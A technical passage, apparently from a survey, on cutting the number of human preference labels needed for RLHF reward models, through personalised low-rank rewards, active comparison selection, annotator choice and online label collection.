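$$2w-(1-w)=3w-1.$$

Someone with $w=0.8$ chooses the short answer 80% of the time, and someone with $w=0.2$ chooses it 40% of the time. After $n$ comparisons of this kind, the standard error of $w$ is at least $0.67/\sqrt n$, which is 0.33 for four labels, 0.21 for ten and 0.09 for fifty. Ten labels are usually enough to distinguish someone who loves brevity from someone who loves detail, but not to reliably separate weights of 0.5 and 0.7.

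The personalised scores can be used directly to pick the best of several responses. Training a policy for every person would take a lot of compute, so Bose and colleagues suggest training one policy per basis reward and combining the policies according to each person's weights.

### How many labels a new annotator needs

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single Bradley-Terry reward model on three datasets. The last two columns show accuracy for people whose labels were not used to fit the basis rewards.

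| Dataset | People and labels used for the basis | Labels per new person | Single model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated people) | 1,000 people, 45 each | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 20 people, 150 each | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM (conversations) | 643 people, about 4 each | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is the least surprising, because each simulated person's taste is a mixture of ten reward models, which fits LoRe's assumption exactly. The table's figures are for the most varied population. When the simulated people had more similar tastes, the gain fell from 6.9 points to 3.0.

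In the Reddit experiment, LoRe predicted 66.2% of the new annotators' choices using 3,000 labels, 100 from each of the 20 original annotators and 50 from each of the 20 new ones. The single model predicted 64.3% using the same number of labels, all from the original annotators. The 1.9-point difference is modest, since each figure varied by more than a point between random splits of the data.

The gain on PRISM is hard to interpret because it was the largest but came from the fewest labels. Four labels provide little information about a person's taste, yet the model predicted new people's choices exactly as accurately as those of the people whose labels trained the basis. The basis rewards may simply have made a better general reward model than the single head did. Testing with the same average weights for every new person would show how much of the ten-point gain came from personalisation.

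Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites ten comparisons per person as enough for the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. That method chooses each comparison to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Ten labels cost \$5 at \$0.50 each, or \$200 from an expert at \$20 each. Getting a predictable error of 0.1 in the scores requires more labels. With five basis rewards, four weights are free, so the rule of thumb gives $4\times4/0.1=160$ labels, even if the basis is perfect.

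*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises such methods for fitting each person's weights separately and ignoring the uncertainty in those weights. This is a serious weakness when a person has given only four or ten labels. One remedy is to start with the average weights of earlier annotators and adjust them for the new person only as labels accumulate.

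### People the shared rewards do not fit

A new person's labels can only adjust the weights on the existing basis rewards. If those rewards measure brevity and detail, and the person cares mainly about whether an answer cites its sources, no choice of weights will capture that preference. More labels from that person make the weights more precise but do not reduce this error. The team can detect the problem by holding back some of the new person's labels and checking whether the personalised scores predict them. Fixing it requires new basis rewards, and therefore many more labels.

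LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, which further limits the tastes it can represent. If every basis reward favours formal language to some degree, no mixture can describe someone who dislikes it. Freedman allows negative weights in a system that keeps the basis fixed and fits weights for new annotators as a society's values change. Her simulated annotators include 16th-century traditionalists with a weight of $-1.0$ on equality and 21st-century progressives with a weight of 1.2. Negative weights let one basis reward represent both groups, but they also make it easier to fit noise when there are few labels.

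The benefit also depends on how much people disagree. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods, not including LoRe, on three datasets. The methods differed by up to 36% on a synthetic dataset built from opposing preferences, but nearly all performed about equally well on Reddit TL;DR. The majority vote on Reddit TL;DR matched each of the five annotators between 81% and 87% of the time, so personalisation had little to add. They also consider PRISM too small to model individual annotators well, which is another reason to doubt LoRe's ten-point gain.

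In these tests, the best method that shared data improved on training a separate reward model for each person by at most 6%. But each person in the datasets had supplied thousands of labels, and sharing should help most when people supply few. For new people with 30 to 300 labels, a method trained in advance to adapt from small samples was nearly as accurate as individual models trained on the full data. Reusing the reward model of the most similar earlier person was barely better than using one model for everyone.

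Personalisation can also weaken a reward model's existing abilities. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a general reward model on one person's labels, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. The drop occurred with the two synthetic datasets, where people disagreed strongly, and was negligible with TL;DR. A team that buys labels for personalisation should therefore keep some general comparisons for testing.

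### A small subspace of network weights

Low-dimensional structure can also reduce the labels needed from one person. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, apply it to the weights of a neural reward model for simulated robots and mazes. The network has more than 4,000 weights, but their method, PreferenceEKF, adjusts only 200 numbers $z$:

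$$\theta=\theta_0+Az.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is a starting network and $A$ is a fixed matrix that converts the 200 numbers in $z$ into changes to all the weights. To build $A$, the researchers train the network briefly on eight labels, save 200 snapshots of its weights and find the main directions in which the snapshots differ. Each new label then updates a normal distribution over $z$. Tracking the uncertainty in $z$ takes a matrix of 40,000 entries, compared with more than 16 million for the full network. Samples from the distribution show which comparisons the reward model is unsure about.

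With 60 more labels per task, simulated from known rewards, the method predicted held-out labels better than three of the four alternatives and about as well as the fourth, which took more than 60 times as long to run. Randomly chosen directions worked about as well as the snapshots once the subspace was large enough. Policies trained with the different methods' reward models performed about equally well, despite the differences in prediction accuracy.

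Even with simulated labels, choosing the most informative comparisons gave no clear advantage over choosing at random ($p=0.077$). On real labels from a crowd, active selection did not beat random selection for any method, and none of the reward models fitted well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had conflicting preferences. PreferenceEKF assumes a single annotator, and its normal distribution has only one peak, so the method cannot represent two groups with opposite tastes. The results are encouraging for learning one person's preferences in control tasks, but they do not yet support using the method for a language model with many annotators.

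### The average reward cannot be learned from anonymous labels

Many teams want one policy for everybody, and a natural target is the average of people's rewards. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that if the labels do not show who gave them, no method can learn even the ranking by average reward, however many labels it uses.

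Two populations with the same labels and opposite averages show why. In one, everybody prefers response A to response B by 0.2 points, and A wins 55% of comparisons. In the other, 75% of people prefer A by 1 point and 25% prefer B by 6. A wins there with probability

$$0.75\,\sigma(1)+0.25\,\sigma(-6)\approx0.55,$$

but the average score difference is $0.75\times1-0.25\times6=-0.75$, in favour of B. The logistic curve flattens out, so a preference of 6 points affects the labels little more than a preference of 3 does.

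With unlimited anonymous labels, ordinary reward modelling and DPO rank responses by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative, a measure called the *Borda count*. This ranking depends on which alternatives the team included. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 survey questions and found that changing the mix of alternatives could change the ranking for 306 of them and the top answer for 136.

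Knowing that two labels came from the same person already helps. If people in the example could judge the same pair twice without remembering their first answer, they would repeat their choice about 50% of the time in the first population and 70% in the second. In practice, a model can estimate this consistency from different comparisons by the same person. Shirali and colleagues use the estimate to correct DPO for the variance in people's score differences:

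$$P(A\succ B)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference. The correction is only approximate. In the second population it raises the predicted probability from 0.32 to 0.68, overshooting the true 0.55.

DPO has another problem even when the team knows each annotator's type. Shirali and colleagues show that with more than three types, a loss of the standard form must discard every comparison on which the types disagree to reliably find the best policy for the average reward. With four types and nearly even comparisons, all four agree about one time in eight, so each usable comparison requires about 32 labels on average.

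They recommend fitting a reward function for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the labels. A low-rank model makes this easier, because averaging people's weights on the basis rewards gives the average reward directly. Careful annotators still have more influence on this average, because consistent choices and strong preferences have the same effect in the Bradley-Terry model.

The loss from ignoring annotators' identities may be small in practice. In an experiment with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text, an ordinary reward model trained on labels without identities agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%, but the researchers redrew the simulated labels until the types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. Storing an anonymous annotator ID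 with each label costs almost nothing and lets a team fit a low-rank model later without buying the labels again.

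## Choosing which comparisons to send to annotators

Sparse and low-rank models save labels by limiting the forms the reward can take. A team can also save labels by choosing which comparisons annotators see. When a language model writes the responses, a team can easily have 100,000 unlabelled comparisons and only enough money to label 5,000. *Active learning* uses the labels collected so far to decide which ones to buy next. In the simplest case, the pool is fixed, and all the prompts and responses exist before labelling starts. In other cases, the policy keeps producing new responses during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection with random choice in this second setting.

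### The Fisher information of one comparison

Take a comparison with feature difference $z$, and let $p=\sigma(\theta^\top z)$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. The log-probability of the label is $\log p$ if the annotator picks the first response and $\log(1-p)$ otherwise. Its slope with respect to the weights is $(1-p)z$ in the first case and $-pz$ in the second. The average slope is zero, and the average of the slope times its own transpose is

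$$p(1-p)^2zz^\top+(1-p)p^2zz^\top=p(1-p)\,zz^\top.$$

This matrix is the *Fisher information* of the comparison. Its sum over all labels is $I$, and when there are many labels, $I^{-1}$ approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The variance of the predicted score difference for any comparison $z$ is then about $z^\top I^{-1}z$.

The factor $zz^\top$ depends on which features differ and by how much, and the factor $p(1-p)$ depends on how predictable the label is. This second factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.09 at $p=0.9$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, so for the same feature difference, one label on an even comparison gives about as much information as 25 labels on a comparison that 99% of annotators would decide the same way. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either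 player.

The ideal comparison therefore has responses that differ greatly in their features but still split the annotators. These two aims can conflict. With a single feature of weight 1, a feature difference of 1 gives information of 0.20, a difference of 2.4 gives the maximum of 0.44, and a difference of 4 only 0.28. With thousands of features, both are easier to achieve because two responses can differ in many ways whose effects on the score cancel out.

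### D-optimal and G-optimal design

To choose between comparisons, a team has to reduce the information matrix to a single number. *D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of the matrix. This minimises the volume of the ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the weights that fit the labels reasonably well, because that volume is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det I}$. *G-optimal* design minimises the largest prediction variance $z^\top I^{-1}z$ in the pool.

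Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the D-optimal and G-optimal criteria have the same solution if $p(1-p)$ is equal for all comparisons and the team can divide its labels among them in any proportions. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses this result to replace the G-optimal problem, which is hard to solve directly, with the D-optimal one. For nearly even comparisons, the largest variance at the solution is $4d/n$. Under random labelling, $4d/n is the average variance over the labelled comparisons, and some comparisons have a much higher variance. An optimal design keeps the variance of every prediction in the pool at or below that average, but this bound still grows in proportion to $d$.

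No computer can check every possible set of 5,000 comparisons, so most methods choose greedily, adding the comparison that raises the determinant most. One new label multiplies the determinant by

$$1+p(1-p)\,z^\top I^{-1}z,$$

so each candidate requires only one short calculation.

In the following example, the current weights are $(1,0)$. The information matrix starts with 0.1 in both diagonal entries, as it would with a weak ridge penalty. The last three columns show the factor by which each candidate would multiply the matrix's determinant.

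| Candidate | $z$ | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | First label | Second label | Third label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(4,0)$ | 0.98 | 0.018 | 3.83 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| B | $(2,0)$ | 0.88 | 0.105 | 5.20 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| C | $(0,1)$ | 0.50 | 0.250 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 1.71 |
| D | $(1,1)$ | 0.73 | 0.197 | 4.93 | 3.34 | 1.94 |

The greedy rule picks B first. Another label on the first feature would then add little, so the rule picks C next, and then D, which involves both features. These three labels raise the determinant from 0.01 to 0.35. *Uncertainty sampling*, which always chooses the comparison closest to $p=0.5$, would use all three labels on C, giving no information about the first feature and a determinant of only 0.085. Always choosing the comparison with the largest variance would use all three on A, whose label is nearly certain, and give a determinant of 0.095.

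The example keeps the weights fixed for simplicity. In practice, the team refits them as labels arrive, because $p$ depends on the weights. Early estimates of $p$ can be badly wrong, so the first batch should be random or cover many kinds of prompt.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the greedy rule, which is guaranteed to achieve at least $1-1/e$, or 63%, of the largest possible increase in the logarithm of the determinant. Their algorithm collects a batch of candidates and stops buying labels once the determinant matches what labelling every candidate once would have given. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, it reached the highest reward with far fewer labels than the same algorithm without the design step. The task's own reward function generated the preferences, so the labels had only whatever human-like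 inconsistency the simulation included.

Shen, Sun and Ton tested eight selection rules on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two D-optimal rules, applied to the features of the last layer, performed best and most consistently. One used only the new batch, and the other also used the information from earlier labels.

The determinant does not show which errors would harm the final policy. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) therefore weights errors by $C$, the curvature of the policy around its optimum. The expected weighted error is roughly $\mathrm{tr}(C\,I^{-1})$, and the paper proves that a trace of this kind governs both the guarantee for DPO and the best result any method could achieve. If the policy barely depends on the second feature in the example above, this criterion would allocate most of the budget to the first.

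### Comparisons whose answer is already clear

Zhao and Jun object that D- and G-optimal design reduce uncertainty even where it no longer affects the ranking. Suppose the estimated score difference is $3\pm2$ for one comparison and $0.2\pm0.5$ for another. The first interval is four times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so it is already clear which response is better. The second interval runs from $-0.3$ to $0.7$, so either response could still be better.

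Their greedy rule labels the comparison with the largest value of

$$D_t(z)-|\hat\theta_t^\top z|,$$

where $D_t(z)$ is half the width of the interval and $|\hat\theta_t^\top z|$ is the estimated margin. This value is how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. It is $2-3=-1$ for the first comparison and $0.5-0.2=0.3$ for the second, so the rule labels the second.

They prove that the saving can be large in an example with $d$ comparisons, each of which involves a different feature. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number $\varepsilon$. Finding the sign of a weight takes a number of labels proportional to one over its square. A rule that keeps all the intervals about equally wide has to label every comparison as often as the hardest one, for a total of order $d/\varepsilon^2$. The greedy rule stops labelling each comparison once its sign is clear and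 needs only about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these are

$$\frac{100}{0.1^2}=10{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad 100+\frac{1}{0.1^2}=200,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The constants matter for a budget. If the team requires each estimate to be two standard errors from zero, an easy comparison takes about 20 labels and the hard one about 1,600. The totals become 203,000 and 3,600 labels, which cost roughly \$100,000 and \$1,800 at \$0.50 each. The first total is still more than 50 times the second.

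However, the whole saving in labels comes from requiring an answer to the hard comparison, where annotators prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time and choosing the wrong one loses just 0.1 of reward. A team that left that comparison unresolved could settle the other 99 by splitting about 2,000 labels evenly, with almost no need for a more sophisticated rule.

Zhao and Jun's second algorithm computes in advance how to divide the labels in each round. The leading term of its label count is close to the theoretical minimum when score differences are moderate. But its guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows with $d^2$, which comes to more than 5 billion labels for 2,048 features. Their simulations used a version with a warm-up of only $5d$ labels.

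### Tests on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They froze the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, trained a linear head on its features, and requested labels in batches of 50. Across 50 random splits of the data, the greedy rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences, on average, than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other active methods.

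D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. This fits the formula for the greedy rule. Early on, the intervals are wide and $D_t(z)$ dominates, so the rule explores as D-optimal design does. Later the margin matters more, and the rule concentrates on close comparisons. Zhao and Jun also say that D-optimal design falls behind because it ignores the labels, but this can't be the full explanation because the version they define uses the labels to estimate $p(1-p)$.

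They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, with two larger reward models as judges. The greedy rule had a higher average score than each of the five alternatives at all three budgets and with both judges. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. For a linear head on frozen features, the evidence favours the greedy rule over random selection, but there is weaker evidence that it improves much on D-optimal design.

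A simulation with 100 comparisons shows how uncertainty sampling can fail. Forty of the comparisons had small margins and differed from the rest mainly along one shared direction. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on these forty, which left wide intervals on many easy comparisons. The second algorithm resolved more comparisons than any alternative at about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, though this measure favours it somewhat because it is designed to resolve comparisons.

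### Choosing the annotator as well

Annotators differ in reliability, so a team can also choose who labels each comparison. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) model an annotator's reliability on each topic as a factor $\beta$ that multiplies the score difference $\theta^\top z$ in the Bradley-Terry model. The Fisher information from one comparison is then $\beta^2p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, with $p=\sigma(\beta\theta^\top z)$. Their algorithm tries every combination of comparison and annotator and picks the one that most increases the determinant of the total information matrix.

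The most reliable annotator is provably not always the most informative. The table shows $\beta^2p(1-p)$ for a close comparison (a score difference of 0.5) and a clear one (a difference of 4).

| Reliability $\beta$ | Close comparison | Clear comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.062 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.001 |

A reliable annotator is far more informative than a less reliable one when two responses are close in quality. If one response is clearly better, the reliable annotator almost always chooses it, while the less reliable annotator's occasional mistakes help show how large the difference is. Those mistakes provide little information, though, and it is more about the size of the difference than about which response is better.

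Liu and colleagues conclude that teams should not rely only on lawyers for legal questions. The theorem gives limited support for this, because it assumes the team knows every annotator's reliability and that non-lawyers' mistakes are random, not systematic. The rule also does not account for price. A simple correction would be to divide the gain in the log-determinant by the cost of the label. This would often favour cheap annotators, and would give a better reason for using them than the theorem does.

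To test on real preferences, Liu and colleagues used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, sorted into 22 topics and 14 groups of annotators. They trained a linear head on 3,072 frozen features with a budget of 5,000 labels, then used the resulting reward model to choose among two to four responses to each prompt. The table gives the average score people had given the chosen responses.

| Method | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
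|---|---|---|
| Choose comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Choose annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Random | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Choose comparisons only (D-optimal) | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Choose comparisons only (widest interval) | 66.2 | 66.1 |

Choosing both gained 0.5 to 1.0 points over random selection. Choosing only the comparisons was worse than random, and choosing the widest interval was worse by about three points. On an easy set of general requests from the RewardBench test suite, the full method reached about 90% accuracy, compared with about 80% for random selection. Choosing only the comparisons was slightly better than random there with batches of 50 and slightly worse with batches of 100.

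These results suggest that on PRISM, the choice of annotator mattered more than the choice of comparison. But the algorithm needs a reliability value for every group and topic, 308 in total, of which 14 are fixed by convention. Liu and colleagues estimated the rest from existing preference data, whereas a new project would first have to buy labels to do so.

### Tournament pairing

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapt the Swiss tournament from chess, in which each round pairs players with similar results so far. Their version, Swiss InfoGain, scores every possible pair by $p(1-p)$ and favours the pairs with the highest scores. After each round, it updates the ratings and pairs the items again.

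One simulation compared methods on 100 items with hidden scores, using the correlation between true and estimated scores. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to achieve a higher correlation. Swiss InfoGain would therefore need about 86% fewer comparisons.

The Fisher information does not explain a saving that large. Given the spread of scores in the simulation, $p(1-p)$ averages about 0.17 for random pairs and cannot exceed 0.25, so perfect pairing should save at most about a third of the labels. The simulated annotators could also declare a tie, which adds some information about close pairs. Part of the difference may come from the random-pair baseline, which Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos fitted with only 20 small gradient steps.

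The method also estimates a separate score for each item without using features, so it can't score responses outside the tournament. It could suit a team that wants to rank 100 candidate responses to one important prompt, or 100 models. Training a reward model that must generalise across thousands of prompts requires a selection rule that uses features.

### Building pairs from the best of several responses

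A team can build pairs instead of choosing from existing ones, by pairing the best of $N$ responses with another. A larger $N$ gives wider margins but worse coverage. Pukdee and colleagues show that it also changes the reward function that the model learns.

Let $F$ be the share of generated responses that are no better than a given response. When there are many possible responses, the chance that this one is the best of $N$ is about $NF^{N-1}$ times its chance of being a random draw. If the preferred response is the best of $N$ and the rejected response is an independent random draw, the Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data learns the logarithm of that ratio, which is $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant. If the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of $N$, the learned reward is $(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$ plus a constant. Both rewards rank responses correctly, but the gaps in reward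 depend on percentiles and $N$, not on how strongly people prefer one response to another.

| Responses | Best against random, $N=2$ | Best against random, $N=8$ | Best against worst, $N=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th and 5th percentiles | 0.69 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| 95th and 90th percentiles | 0.05 | 0.4 | 5.2 |

Comparing the best response with a random one trains the reward model to separate bad responses from worse ones, but leaves almost no gap in reward between good and very good ones. This is a weakness because PPO mostly has to choose among good responses. Comparing the best response with the worst avoids this problem. Changing $N$ also rescales the reward, so the team has to adjust the KL penalty. Both responses usually come from the same set of $N$, which makes the formulas approximate, though they become more accurate as $N$ grows.

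In an experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs built with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs built with $N=2$. A reward model identified the best response, so this step added almost no cost. Pukdee and colleagues say that people could identify it with at most $\log_2N$ comparisons in a knockout tournament, but such a tournament has $\log_2N$ rounds and $N-1$ comparisons. For 2,048 sets of 16, people would have to make 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as they would to label the 8,192 ordinary pairs. The method saves human labels only if annotators can spot the best response at a glance, as they might with images, or if a model does most of the sorting.

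The mix of generated responses also matters, because the learned gap between two responses grows with the share of responses that fall between them. On safety prompts, adding more low-scoring responses improved accuracy and adding more high-scoring ones reduced it, probably because the test required separating harmful answers from acceptable ones. On school mathematics problems, adding more top-scoring solutions also lowered accuracy. A team can adjust the mix before paying for labels by changing the model that writes the responses or by filtering its output.

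### Batches, features and near-ties

Choosing one comparison at a time uses the latest information but leaves annotators waiting. Choosing moderate batches reduces the wait with little loss of accuracy. In simulations with 1,000 labels, Liu and colleagues found that increasing the batch size from 1 to 100 cut the computing time from 1,001 seconds to 18 and raised the average error in the weights from 1.25 to 1.35, compared with about 3.3 for random selection.

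Commercial contracts involve much larger batches. An order of 25,000 labels in six weekly deliveries means more than 4,000 per batch. Taking the 4,000 comparisons with the highest scores could produce thousands of near-duplicates. The greedy D-optimal rule can avoid this because it can update the information matrix after each pick without waiting for the label. The label affects only the estimate of $p$, which can be updated at the next delivery.

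Frozen features keep these calculations simple. For 4,096 features, the information matrix has about 17 million entries, which is manageable. If the team trains the whole network, the features change, and the team has to run all the labelled comparisons through the new model to recompute the matrix. Shen and colleagues use only the last layer's features, even when the layers below it are trainable. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing features with the gradient of the score difference with respect to all the parameters, but the full information matrix would then be too large to compute and would have to be approximated. A reasonable compromise is to choose comparisons using frozen features and train the full network on the resulting labels, though the information formula is then only a guide.

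The formula gives the most weight to near-ties, but it assumes that annotators still respond to small differences in quality. If annotators guess on half of the comparisons where $p=0.5$, the information in each label falls from 0.25 to $0.5^2\times0.25\approx0.06$, below the 0.09 for a comparison with $p=0.9$ and the same feature difference. Near-ties may also take longer to judge and so cost more. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, active selection had no advantage over random selection on real crowdsourced labels.

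A model can also predict $p=0.5$ because it lacks a feature that people care about, and labels on such comparisons cannot teach it that feature while its representation is frozen. A team can reduce these problems by letting annotators mark a comparison as too close to call and by choosing part of each batch at random. If annotators mark many of the selected comparisons as too close to call, the selection rule is favoring differences that people cannot judge.

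Shen and colleagues found that allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient. This greatly increases the number of possible comparisons to choose from, but people may find them hard to judge. Some of the information they provide is also about how average scores differ between prompts, which is not needed to train the policy.

### Confidence intervals after adaptive selection

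An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the choice of comparisons did not depend on the labels. Active learning breaks this assumption. Suppose people are evenly split on a comparison, and the team checks the labels after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as a 95% interval excludes a tie. The team will find a preference that does not exist about 19% of the time, instead of 5%, because a chance run of labels can end the collection before later labels correct it.

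The interval that Zhao and Jun use has the same limitation. To guarantee the final result, their second algorithm collects new labels for every comparison it chose in the main rounds and fits the reward model only to the new labels, which doubles the number of labels from those rounds. Their greedy rule skips this step, so its intervals are useful for choosing comparisons but do not guarantee that the resulting rankings are correct.

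There are two other theoretical remedies. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a wider confidence region that remains valid however many times the team checks it. Liu and colleagues prove that under their D-optimal rule the estimated weights are approximately normal, with the usual covariance, once the number of labels is large enough. Their proof assumes that the number of features stays fixed while the number of labels grows without limit, so it offers little assurance for 5,000 labels and 3,072 features, which is fewer than two labels per weight. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues describes valid inference with adaptive collection and differing annotators as largely an open problem.

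A team can avoid the difficulty when measuring accuracy by labelling a separate random sample and never using it for training or selection. With 1,000 comparisons, which cost \$500 at \$0.50 each, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 70% is about three percentage points either way. Testing on held-back actively chosen comparisons would make the reward model look less accurate than it is on ordinary requests, because they contain too many near-ties.

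## Collecting labels while the model is being trained

The methods in the previous section mostly choose comparisons from a fixed pool. But the policy changes during training, so its responses gradually become less like those in the pool. In *offline* RLHF, the team buys all its labels on responses from the starting model, then fits the reward model and trains the policy. In *online* RLHF, the current policy generates the responses for each new batch of labels. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalizes the online setting by drawing the responses in round $t$ from a policy $\pi_t$ that depends on the first $t-1$ labels, instead of from the starting policy $\pi_0$.

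### Why labels on fresh responses can be worth more

Suppose the starting model writes an excellent answer 2% of the time. Two random answers to a prompt are then both excellent in one pair out of 2,500, or about eight of 20,000 labeled pairs. If training raises the share of excellent answers to 50%, both answers are excellent in a quarter of pairs, or about 5,000 of the next 20,000. Once most of the model's answers are good, it needs these comparisons to keep improving.

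Fresh labels also correct reward model errors that the policy has learned to exploit. If the reward model overrates confident answers, the policy will write more of them, including confident answers that are wrong. With online collection, annotators see these answers in the next batch and can reject them, which offline collection doesn't allow.

This is probably not the full explanation. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found that online methods had a clear advantage, which neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain alone. Policies trained offline were better at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing good responses.

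Fresh responses have a drawback too, because a policy may give nearly the same answer twice. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. One pair of sampled responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the reward model learns almost nothing from a label on that pair. Another pair from the same sample, "positive" and "Neutral", is a much more useful comparison.

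### Offline, periodic and online training

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared four ways of collecting labels for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They used 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64. A simulator replaced the human annotators. It scored both responses with a reward model, built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, then drew a label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The win rate is the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained model's answer to the starting model's across 1,000 new prompts.

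| Method | Source of the responses | Model updates | Pair that gets a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Policy from the last refresh | Full retraining every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Random |
| Online with exploration | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Chosen by uncertainty |

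Periodic training works better with shorter periods, but each refresh requires retraining both models on all the labels collected so far. Online training avoids this by making small updates to the existing models.

In each online step, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the simulated annotator compares two of the 16 for each prompt. The reward model is updated on the 64 labels. The policy then trains on the labelled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. It also trains on 64 more prompts, for which only the reward model provides scores.

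The policy's training signal for a response $y$ compared with $y'$ is $p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the reward model's predicted probability that $y$ is preferred. If that probability is 0.8, the signal is $+0.3$ for $y$ and $-0.3$ for $y'$. The update raises or lowers the probability of each response in proportion to its signal. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent weights.

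Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best version improved on offline training but was not competitive with the online method in the table.

### The affirmative nudge

Online training often improves the policy for a while and then ruins it. A team can go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse or use a lower learning rate, but both remedies led to lower win rates than the one Asghari and colleagues propose. They add a small positive number $\varepsilon$, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every signal:

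$$p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, a value chosen here for illustration, the signals of $+0.3$ and $-0.3$ become $+0.35$ and $-0.25$.

The paper shows that the nudge prevents the collapse but does not explain why. One likely reason is that lowering the probability of a losing response raises the probability of everything else, including nonsense that the policy has never written and the reward model has never scored. When the policy writes responses for labelling, it picks each token from the five most likely. The nudge raises the probability of text chosen this way, which would counteract a slow drift towards unlikely tokens.

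### Representing uncertainty with an ensemble

The algorithm needs a measure of the reward model's uncertainty to choose informative pairs. A single predicted probability of 0.5 is ambiguous, because it could mean that the two responses are equally good or that the model has learned nothing about them. An *epistemic neural network* separates these cases by representing many plausible reward functions at once, with an extra input that selects one of them.

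Asghari and colleagues use an ensemble of 100 reward functions. All of them take the same language-model features as input, and each has its own two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. The random networks make the members' predictions differ at first. As labels arrive, every member is trained to predict the same choices, so their predictions converge for responses like those already labelled but still differ for other responses. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the number of parameters.

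The algorithm then gets a label for the pair for which the members' predicted probabilities have the largest variance. With 16 responses to a prompt, there are 120 pairs to choose from. The table shows three pairs for an ensemble that splits into two halves. The last column is the expected information about which half is right from one label.

| Pair | First half predicts | Second half predicts | Variance | Information |
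|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Known tie | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Disputed | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.28 bits |

Uncertainty sampling uses only the average prediction, so it could not distinguish the known tie from the disputed pair. With a linear head, the variance is approximately $(p(1-p))^2z^\top I^{-1}z$, which combines the same quantities as D-optimal design. The ensemble does not require the head to be linear.

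### Thompson sampling

The approach builds on *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model, which then picked the best of 100 responses from Gemini Nano. Using an ensemble with ten members, they compared the variance rule with *double Thompson sampling*. This method picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the response that member scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different response to compare with the first.

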